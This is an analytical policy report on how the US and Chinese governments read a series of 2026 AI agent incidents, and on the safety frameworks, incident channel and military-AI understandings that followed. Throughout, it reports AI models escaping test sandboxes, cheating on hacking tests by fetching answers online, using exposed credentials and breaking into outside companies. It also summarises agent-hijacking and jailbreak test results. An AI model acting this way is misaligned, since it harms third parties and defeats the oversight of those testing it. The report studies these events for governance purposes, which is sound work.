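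Nobody in the articles from Global Times, Xinhua, state television, Legal Daily and the Ministry of State Security asks whether GLM-5.2 would have tried to escape from the same test. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted in the Xinhua analysis, comes closest when he warns that users may remove a model's built-in safeguards after its public release. That warning applies to GLM-5.2 at least as much as to any American model.

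A Chinese laboratory would not need American secrets to test whether a Chinese model would also break into an outside company. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere had described the test, ExploitGym, in a public paper in May. The laboratory could give the model similar tasks, including some impossible ones, inside a sealed network that also contained a fake outside company holding the answers, and count how often the model broke in.

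### Four American companies

The intrusion soon stopped looking like an isolated event. On 28 July OpenAI acknowledged a few other cases in which its models had used login details they found exposed online. In *OpenAI发现更多AI智能体失控迹象* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a Reuters report that more of OpenAI's agents had left their controlled environments, apparently with limited effects.

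Other companies then disclosed cases of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covered four in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

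Chinese readers heard about the wider pattern of incidents. On 29 September, a business newspaper ran the headline *OpenAI最强大模型遭停训，多起AI失控事件曝光* ("Training of OpenAI's most powerful model stopped, several cases of AI loss of control come to light") (林, 2026).

Reports of similar break-ins from other companies would make it harder to blame OpenAI alone. The official in the earlier example initially gives the flaw a 40% chance of being common, or odds of about 0.67 to 1. Suppose any other leading company has a 60% chance of reporting a similar break-in if the flaw is common, and 20% if each company's problems are its own. Each new report then triples the odds. Three independent reports would raise them to 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

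The reports were probably not independent, though. OpenAI's admission gave other companies a reason to search their logs, and the companies may have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests. If the three reports together provide only as much evidence as one independent report, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

Even the higher figure would not settle the matter for Beijing, because all four companies are American. If American companies are all rushing their tests to compete with each other, they would all have such incidents, and Chinese companies might still be safe. An official can therefore blame the whole American industry instead of one firm. *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026), an article from the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网), contains material for this argument. Its headline says that OpenAI noticed the trouble its model had caused only after Chinese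 AI had come to the rescue. The article also quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an American safety group, who asked how much any leading company would spend on tedious safety work without government regulation.

Comparing public disclosures can also be unfair, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds appears more dangerous than one that never searches. To tell whether the flaw is in the technology or in American industry, Chinese officials would need results from equally careful searches at Chinese companies.

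### If the victim had been Chinese

The agents picked Hugging Face because they inferred that it had the answers. If a Chinese site had seemed more likely to have them, the agents might have attacked it instead. The code and the reason for the attack would have been the same, but Chinese officials would have seen a sophisticated attack by an unknown party on a Chinese company.

Chinese officials would probably have suspected Washington first. China had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its National Time Service Center nine months earlier, and the trail would eventually have led to OpenAI, which had won a Pentagon contract in 2025. OpenAI's explanation that its models had been cheating on a test might have sounded as unlikely in Beijing as the CIA's explanation that the US had bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the agency had mislocated the intended target.

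The victim's nationality helped make the accident believable. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and then damaged Hugging Face, another American company, so nobody in Beijing had much reason to suspect a plot. The United States had suffered no such harm to its own side when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If the victim had been Chinese, OpenAI could still have pointed to the damage on its own network, but Chinese investigators would have wanted to see the original logs, and American officials might have hesitated to let a rival study how such capable models attack.

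Cooperation with a Chinese victim would also have been slower. OpenAI and Hugging Face already worked together, and they published a joint account a day after their first contact about the intrusion. A Chinese company might have needed its government's permission to share evidence, and Washington had not yet announced plans for an AI incident line with Beijing. Chinese state media would also have had no rescue to celebrate, because a Chinese company using a Chinese model would have surprised nobody. Their coverage would have focused on the danger and the American culprit, and it would probably have been much angrier.

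### If OpenAI had stayed silent

If OpenAI had stayed silent, Chinese media could still have told the rescue story, because Hugging Face had already published its account and praised GLM-5.2. But they would have had no reason to write about a loss of control. The public would have known only that someone had attacked Hugging Face with AI agents, and experts on both sides would have discussed how to stop hackers from using such tools.

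Americans might well have suspected China, because one of Hugging Face's two guesses was an open-weight model without safeguards, and Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models. Officials who already wanted to restrict those Chinese models could have cited the attack as another reason to do so, even though one of them, GLM-5.2, had helped to investigate it.

OpenAI might not have been able to keep the secret for long. Guancha's article, which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it. Several people inside or close to OpenAI also spoke to Reuters. If an investigation or a leak had revealed the truth after Americans had blamed a Chinese model, Beijing could have accused OpenAI of a cover-up and Washington of helping it. Chinese officials would then have found it much easier to dismiss later warnings from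 American laboratories about misaligned models.

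## Misbehaving Chinese models, as read in Washington and London

Western governments had a Chinese case to interpret in early August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI of Beijing, had bypassed a test environment that used British government software and had found the answers online. The case is much milder than OpenAI's because K3 did not attack anyone.

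### A reply about settings

The press overstated Britain's part in the episode. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* described an environment developed by the UK's AI institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had written the software, which anyone can use for free, but Frontier had set up and run the test. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes an AISI representative as saying that the institute was not involved, that its tool had no "inherent vulnerability", and that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. The representative attributed the problem to how Frontier had configured the tool.

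This reply defended the software without criticising Moonshot or China, but it didn't explain why K3 cheated when an open internet connection gave it the chance. AISI already had findings that might have helped. In July, it had reported that all five models it tested for cheating in hacking exercises had attempted it, and all five were American. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for one of Anthropic's Claude models, over 475 runs each. In late July, AISI also saw agents running on two American models go beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs.

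Moonshot did not immediately comment. Neither Insurance Journal nor The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) quotes an American official, a British minister or anyone in Beijing. A September Reuters article in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), treats K3 as a sign that Chinese models could evade controls "like their US counterparts", but cites no official for that view. In this coverage, no official describes the escape as a Chinese weakness or as a weakness of advanced models in general.

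Frontier described it as both. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model", which anyone could download. Frontier also warned that any capable model that can run commands on a computer would look for the same kind of leak.

Governments had several possible reasons to say little. Nobody was hurt, and the British institute disputed the only account of the episode. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all just disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations, so an American official who blamed K3's behaviour on China would have faced awkward questions about American models. A Chinese official who defended K3 would have drawn attention to an escape just as state media were celebrating a Chinese model for helping Hugging Face. These are guesses, and officials may have thought the episode too small to matter.

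### What the two governments had tested in July

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had already tested K3 for a different danger, its ability to hack. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used, and with the American models that were best at hacking.

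| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

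The assessment is sober and does not describe K3 as an adversary's model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, presented the results as a contest between countries, which the agencies had encouraged by plotting American and Chinese models as separate trends. Within two weeks, readers could learn that K3 was far behind at hacking and that it was a very good hacking model. Both descriptions are defensible, because a model can be well below the best and still help a criminal.

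All these tests measured how useful K3 would be to an attacker, which is a question about misuse. They did not measure how often K3 breaks rules without being asked to. The agencies updated the assessment on 12 August, after news of the escape, but added nothing about it.

### How the American evaluations changed

American officials had been much less restrained about an earlier Chinese model. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two main results on security.

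The first concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. The second concerned jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

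These were serious weaknesses that a company choosing a model needed to know about. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* quotes a post in which he added that letting adversaries control AI posed serious risks to American security. His conclusion about foreign AI went well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company and none from Britain, France or any other foreign country.

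Later evaluations were drier. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. That evaluation measured only capability and cost, and quoted no minister. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is more useful on security. It covers a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against the model. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

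GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to build an attack when the task came without a stated criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. CAISI called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The centre used different tests in 2025, so the results do not show exactly how much Chinese models improved. They do show that an official can no longer cite the DeepSeek figures as typical of Chinese AI. (NIST has since listed a publication on the newer GLM-5.3 too.)

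The centre's tone has changed more than its instructions. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the centre's new name but still lists its job as assessing "adversary" systems, which includes looking for backdoors, or hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model. Checking for backdoors is reasonable, but it means that American investigators will consider whether a hostile act was the cause whenever a Chinese model misbehaves.

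### How a common weakness can look like a national one

When officials test only one country's models, a general weakness in AI can look like a national one, even if every result is accurate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so CAISI publishes flaws in Chinese models. AISI's cheating study covered only American models, and a Chinese newspaper could have used it to argue that American AI cheats.

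Comparing open-weight models with closed ones can have the same effect. Developers can add filters that block dangerous requests to their closed models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters. Suppose open models fail a security test half the time and closed models a tenth of the time, whichever country they come from. If nine in ten Chinese models are open but only two in ten American ones are, the average failure rate will be 46% for China and 18% for the United States. A minister could truthfully announce that Chinese models fail more than twice as often, although a model's nationality had no effect on how often it failed.

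CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had some of this problem. For the security tests, the centre used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services with the companies' own filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, and warned that Zhipu's online service, which it did not test, might have given different results. This method suits a bank that plans to download GLM-5.2, but it cannot separate the effect of a Chinese developer from the effect of open weights. One of the four American models in the DeepSeek study was open-weight, but NIST's summary gives only combined security results for the American models.

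AISI has also grouped models by whether their weights are open. In its July study of how far open-weight models lagged in hacking, it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model. Both are Chinese, so even this neutral category produced an all-Chinese list. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that where a model was built, and by whom, reveals little about how to govern it. It notes that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face intrusion ran on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models would have made no difference.

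A fair test of K3's behaviour would put it in the same environment as American models of similar ability, with the same instructions and the same accidental opening to the internet. It would include open and closed models from several companies in each country, and test the closed ones with and without their filters. It would also need many runs, because the one escape Frontier reported isn't enough to estimate how often K3 cheats. With 475 independent runs per model, as in AISI's study, two models would have to differ by about four percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which cheated in 11.4% of runs, is below that threshold.

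Such a test might still find a national difference. If models from five Chinese companies all cheated far more than comparable American ones, officials would have good reason to ask whether Chinese firms did less safety testing or faced weaker rules. Chinese researchers would have to be able to repeat the test, or Beijing would probably dismiss it as another American attempt to discredit its industry.

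### Thorbecke's case for sharing

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reached the opposite conclusion to Lutnick. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), she took K3's escape as evidence that such behaviour is not distinctly American. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and its companies are investing heavily in agents. She argued that if agents are inherently riskier than chatbots, Chinese ones will sooner or later cause worse incidents, and that China and the United States should exchange safety information before that happens.

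Thorbecke doubted that an official hotline would be enough, because governments would use it only after something had gone wrong. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call. She wanted companies and researchers to be able to exchange information directly. She also cited Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate how far China has gone in using AI to improve AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms.

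Some Chinese developers have given warnings that support Thorbecke. She cites a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, was less helpful to her argument, wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but his remark shows that someone can accept that a danger will be shared and take it as a reason to go faster.

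Other companies acted on their warnings. On 14 August Zhipu said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

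Warnings like these can also serve as advertisements, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful. Chatham House notes that some cynics said this of OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. But Zhipu accepted a delay and Moonshot accepted a lower score, which makes their concern more believable. Both worried mainly about what other people would do with their models. Moonshot's precautions do not show that it regarded K3's escape as a warning about misalignment, because teaching a model less about hacking would not necessarily stop it from copying answers through a connection left open.

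### Are the two sides' readings symmetrical?

The American and Chinese warnings are alike in one respect. Lutnick told Americans that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and China's Ministry of State Security told Chinese users to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin. Both cited a real technical weakness and recommended domestic products. Chatham House saw the same pattern in both governments' wider policies, which focus on who may have AI models and much less on what the models do.

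The responses to the summer's escapes were less alike. Chinese state media and the ministry used the Hugging Face intrusion to criticise closed American models, while American officials did not publicly use K3 in a comparable way. Semafor reported that by mid-August the Trump administration had expressed concern about China's open-weight models, but this was part of a wider competition over whose AI other countries would use. The restraint over K3 does not prove that Washington is fairer, because K3 had harmed nobody and American models had recently done worse.

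The American criticism also came with more evidence. CAISI published its tests and methods, so readers could see where Lutnick had exaggerated. The Chinese ministry's article on closed models included no tests. American engineers can also download K3, but Chinese engineers cannot download Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's unreleased prototype, so Washington is better placed to check whether both countries' models share a flaw.

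That advantage has limits. If K3 had broken into an American hospital, engineers would have had to look for a backdoor as well as a shared flaw, and they can rarely tell from a model's parameters whether someone planted a behaviour or training produced it by accident.

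## What Washington and Beijing did after the incidents of summer 2026

The policies that followed the summer's incidents are better evidence of what officials believed than their remarks about a rival's models, which were easy to make. By the end of November 2026 China had a new AI safety framework, and the two governments had announced a regular dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and, by one American account, an understanding about military AI. But some of this might have happened without the incidents, because Chinese officials had already been writing about loss of control for almost two years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

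### What China had accepted by July

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator and mainly for companies. According to The Straits Times, the framework does not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, which would be an extreme case of misalignment.

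The second edition, in September 2025, went further. It described a sudden "leap" in an AI's intelligence that might come before the grab for resources, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also noted growing concern that year about the abuse of open-source models. Chinese specialists were therefore worried about open models well before state media presented one as the rescuer of Hugging Face.

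More specific rules followed on 8 May 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) says the internet regulator issued them with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Developers of AI agents must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The rules list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. The phrase appears to mean an agent that goes wrong during a task, a much more ordinary worry than an AI that seeks power.

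Chinese authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models by 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The benchmark was to cover problems such as data leaks and false answers (Richard Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

It is harder to tell what prompted President Xi Jinping's statement, because it too came in July. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch its intrinsic and derivative risks. He may have had OpenAI in mind, but his wording doesn't establish that. The earlier frameworks already used those two categories of risk, and Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons.

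None of these steps can be credited to the summer's incidents, though the incidents may explain some of Xi's emphasis. These steps also show that Beijing did not need an American disaster or warning to accept in principle that AI could escape human control.

### What the September framework added

The regulator released the third edition on 14 September at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. According to *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), a China Daily article by Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, the 2024 edition covered risks in AI itself and in its uses, the 2025 edition added knock-on effects such as lost jobs, and the 2026 edition focuses more on agents and "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. The new edition also calls for better security in open-source software and supply chains, which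 could mean more work for China's own developers.

Martin points out that the framework is guidance, not law. Wen still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, and recommends matching the level of safety measures to the risks developers find as they innovate.

China would probably have published something like this without the incidents. This was the third September edition in a row, the May rules had already covered agents, and OpenAI had admitted its part in the intrusion less than eight weeks before. Wen attributes the new emphasis to agents that now carry out tasks by themselves, and cites no particular incident.

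OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they escaped, so an obvious response to the July intrusion was to require laboratories to seal test environments properly and report escapes. Neither Wen nor Martin mentions such a requirement. China does require public-facing AI services to pass a security review before launch, but that review comes too late to stop a prototype from breaking out of a laboratory.

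Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who took part in the Munich exercise, told AFP that high-profile incidents acting as "warning shots" had helped push AI up Beijing's list of priorities (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). He also named two other causes, recent jumps in capability and the automation of AI development. All three came within months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

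Tse also said that Chinese policy reflects a view of AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". Officials who think this way will respond to an accident as they would to a bad car crash, with inspections and safety standards, and could take a loss of control seriously without ever considering a halt.

AFP emphasized hacking more than runaway models. It mentioned a team of programmers in California who said they had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. This demonstrated a possible misuse of AI, and the people who could carry it out were in the United States, China's rival. But Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that agents acting without human oversight would also rank very high among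 Beijing's concerns. He thought the two countries' safety problems were mostly alike, although in China they do not "go viral in public".

A binding law would be better evidence of a change. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Chinese diplomat for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

### A warning with a proposal attached

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. But he also urged Washington to restrain Chinese AI.

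Chinese officials and media responded mainly to what he and others wanted done. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun had complained of "threat narratives" in reply to the similar call by Elon Musk and others. Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a Straits Times headline. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

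Yet that same week China's regulator named loss of control as a core risk, and Guo said that faster progress called for quicker measures against it. Chinese officials accepted much of the warning but rejected the remedy, although the replies to Amodei alone gave the impression that Beijing thought the danger was invented.

President Trump also rejected the slowdown, although an American company had proposed it. "We're leading China in AI", he said, and he wanted to keep it that way. Sedensky (2026) adds in *Bessent*, a report for the Associated Press, that Trump thought slowing down would help China catch up. Beijing feared that a slowdown would hold China back. The two objections apply to different kinds of slowdown, so they don't contradict each other.

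Suppose China is eight months behind, which is about what CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's model in May. If American companies stop for six months and Chinese companies carry on, the gap shrinks to about two months, as Trump fears. If both stop for six months, the gap stays at eight months, and China has to agree to remain behind. The two governments could instead cap capability at an agreed level, but Chinese companies would then catch up completely, and Trump's objection would return. Even if both governments fully believed Amodei's warning, they could still reject each of these arrangements if they cared enough about the gap.

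Beijing could also discount the warning because Anthropic would gain from restraints on Chinese AI whether or not advanced models were dangerous. This is a little unfair to Amodei. Asking for both measures is not a sign of bad faith, because a person who sincerely thinks a technology could kill everyone has good reason to keep it from a government he distrusts. But Beijing has no way to check his motives and can easily see that Anthropic would benefit.

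Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told AFP that the two powers were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks", which made cooperation more urgent. He also said China was worried that security might become "a tool to restrict its technological development". An American proposal therefore has a better chance in Beijing if it doesn't affect China's position in the AI race.

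### A channel for incidents

In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of "common goals and common threats". The proposal would not require either government to train fewer models. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also left out American controls on chip exports, the AI issue on which the two governments were most likely to quarrel.

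Washington and Beijing announced the result in separate texts after Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both list a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by or in November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

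The texts use different names for the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout. The difference is odd for a channel meant to carry urgent messages, although both terms almost certainly refer to the same thing.

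Neither text defines an incident, which is a more serious gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be grave enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A week after the announcement, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the alert system as something Washington would propose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

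One advantage of defining incidents by their effect on national security is that a government can send a warning before it knows the cause. In the days before OpenAI's admission, a government that first had to choose between "misuse" and "loss of control" would have waited or chosen wrongly.

But the channel might not have carried a message about Hugging Face. The agents reached limited data at an American company, and officials in Washington could reasonably have decided that national security was not at stake. Beijing would then have learned what happened from OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Sending such a warning also means admitting a failure, so a government will be tempted to decide that the incident was not serious enough to report. And if a gang in a third country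 attacked American hospitals with a downloaded Chinese model, China might have nothing to report, because nobody there would know.

Of all the measures, the channel is still the most likely to have been prompted partly by the summer's incidents. AI had been on the agenda since Trump's visit to Beijing in May, which Fudan University (2026) credited with making dialogue on the subject more pragmatic. The plans from that visit were about keeping the strongest models from criminals and terrorists. The channel would instead deal with incidents involving a country's own models, and the proposal came two months after OpenAI's admission, when three more American companies had reported similar cases. However, Bessent did not publicly give these cases as his reason, so the link is inferred from the timing and subject.

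American officials wanted to show how little they had conceded. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the summit brought "no specific new AI developments", and reports that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

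### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Bessent laid out the plan for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Officials could use these methods to check a rival's warning in their own laboratories, whether it concerned misuse, an accident or misalignment.

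Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before they met. Bessent had kept chips out of the September proposal, but Chinese officials could hardly have ignored the issue.

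EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in public Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump objected because regulation could hamper innovation. Their positions are compatible with a small bilateral agreement but would make a large one very difficult, since China wants the United Nations to be the main forum.

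Bessent announced the most specific outcome a day later in a CNBC interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, and the quotation contains two different rules. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's automatic defences, which must fire at an incoming missile within seconds, could break the first rule but comply with the second.

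China's published account has only the general phrase about human control, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. That is probably why the two governments could agree, since neither army gives up an advantage by promising to keep commanders in charge. After the Minab strike, it is also unclear how many accidents the promise would prevent.

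A less noticed item in the September announcements may do more. According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The item does not mention AI, but if a drone's software fails near Taiwan, the officers involved will need a way to reach their counterparts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the summit mainly for working groups of this sort, which could keep disputes from escalating.

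### Which disasters the measures address

| Measure | Cause it mainly addresses | What is on paper | Did it begin before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practices for guarding the strongest models | Misuse by non-state actors | Press reports and remarks by Bessent | Yes, in May |
| China's third safety framework | Loss of control and accidents with agents | A published text, not binding | Largely |
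| US–China dialogue | Not specified | A line in each government's list | Talks on AI did |
| Incident channel | Any cause, if national security is affected | A line in each list, with no definition of an incident | Apparently not |
| Military crisis memorandum | Military accidents of all kinds | A Chinese statement that it will follow | Unclear |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Military accidents | Bessent's account, and a general phrase from China | Yes, for nuclear weapons |
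| "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Nothing published | Unclear |

Misuse by non-state actors was the subject the two countries had discussed longest. CISS discussed it in Munich in February 2026, in separate meetings with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. CISS's March report has a chapter by Sun Chenghao on terrorists and powerful language models, and another on whether China and the United States can contain the risk together. The two governments took up the subject in May, after the announcement of Mythos but before any of the summer's incidents, so a demonstrated capability was enough to start official talks on misuse.

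Loss of control entered the bilateral agenda later and less clearly. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could both cover it, but neither government's list of September outcomes uses the term. China's own frameworks discuss it at length. The 2025 framework already describes an AI that copies itself and seeks power, so an American official seeking common ground could start there without having to persuade Beijing that the idea makes sense.

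Neither government did much at home. China issued guidance that regulators may or may not enforce. Trump cited the Department of Justice as the main guardrail and wanted no change, but his government agreed to talk with its rival, China, about testing and incidents.

Neither government had halted training by early December 2026, and the dialogue did not commit them even to slowing it. A Chinese newspaper reported a training stop in September, but it concerned only one OpenAI model. A national halt would have to cover every leading developer in the country.
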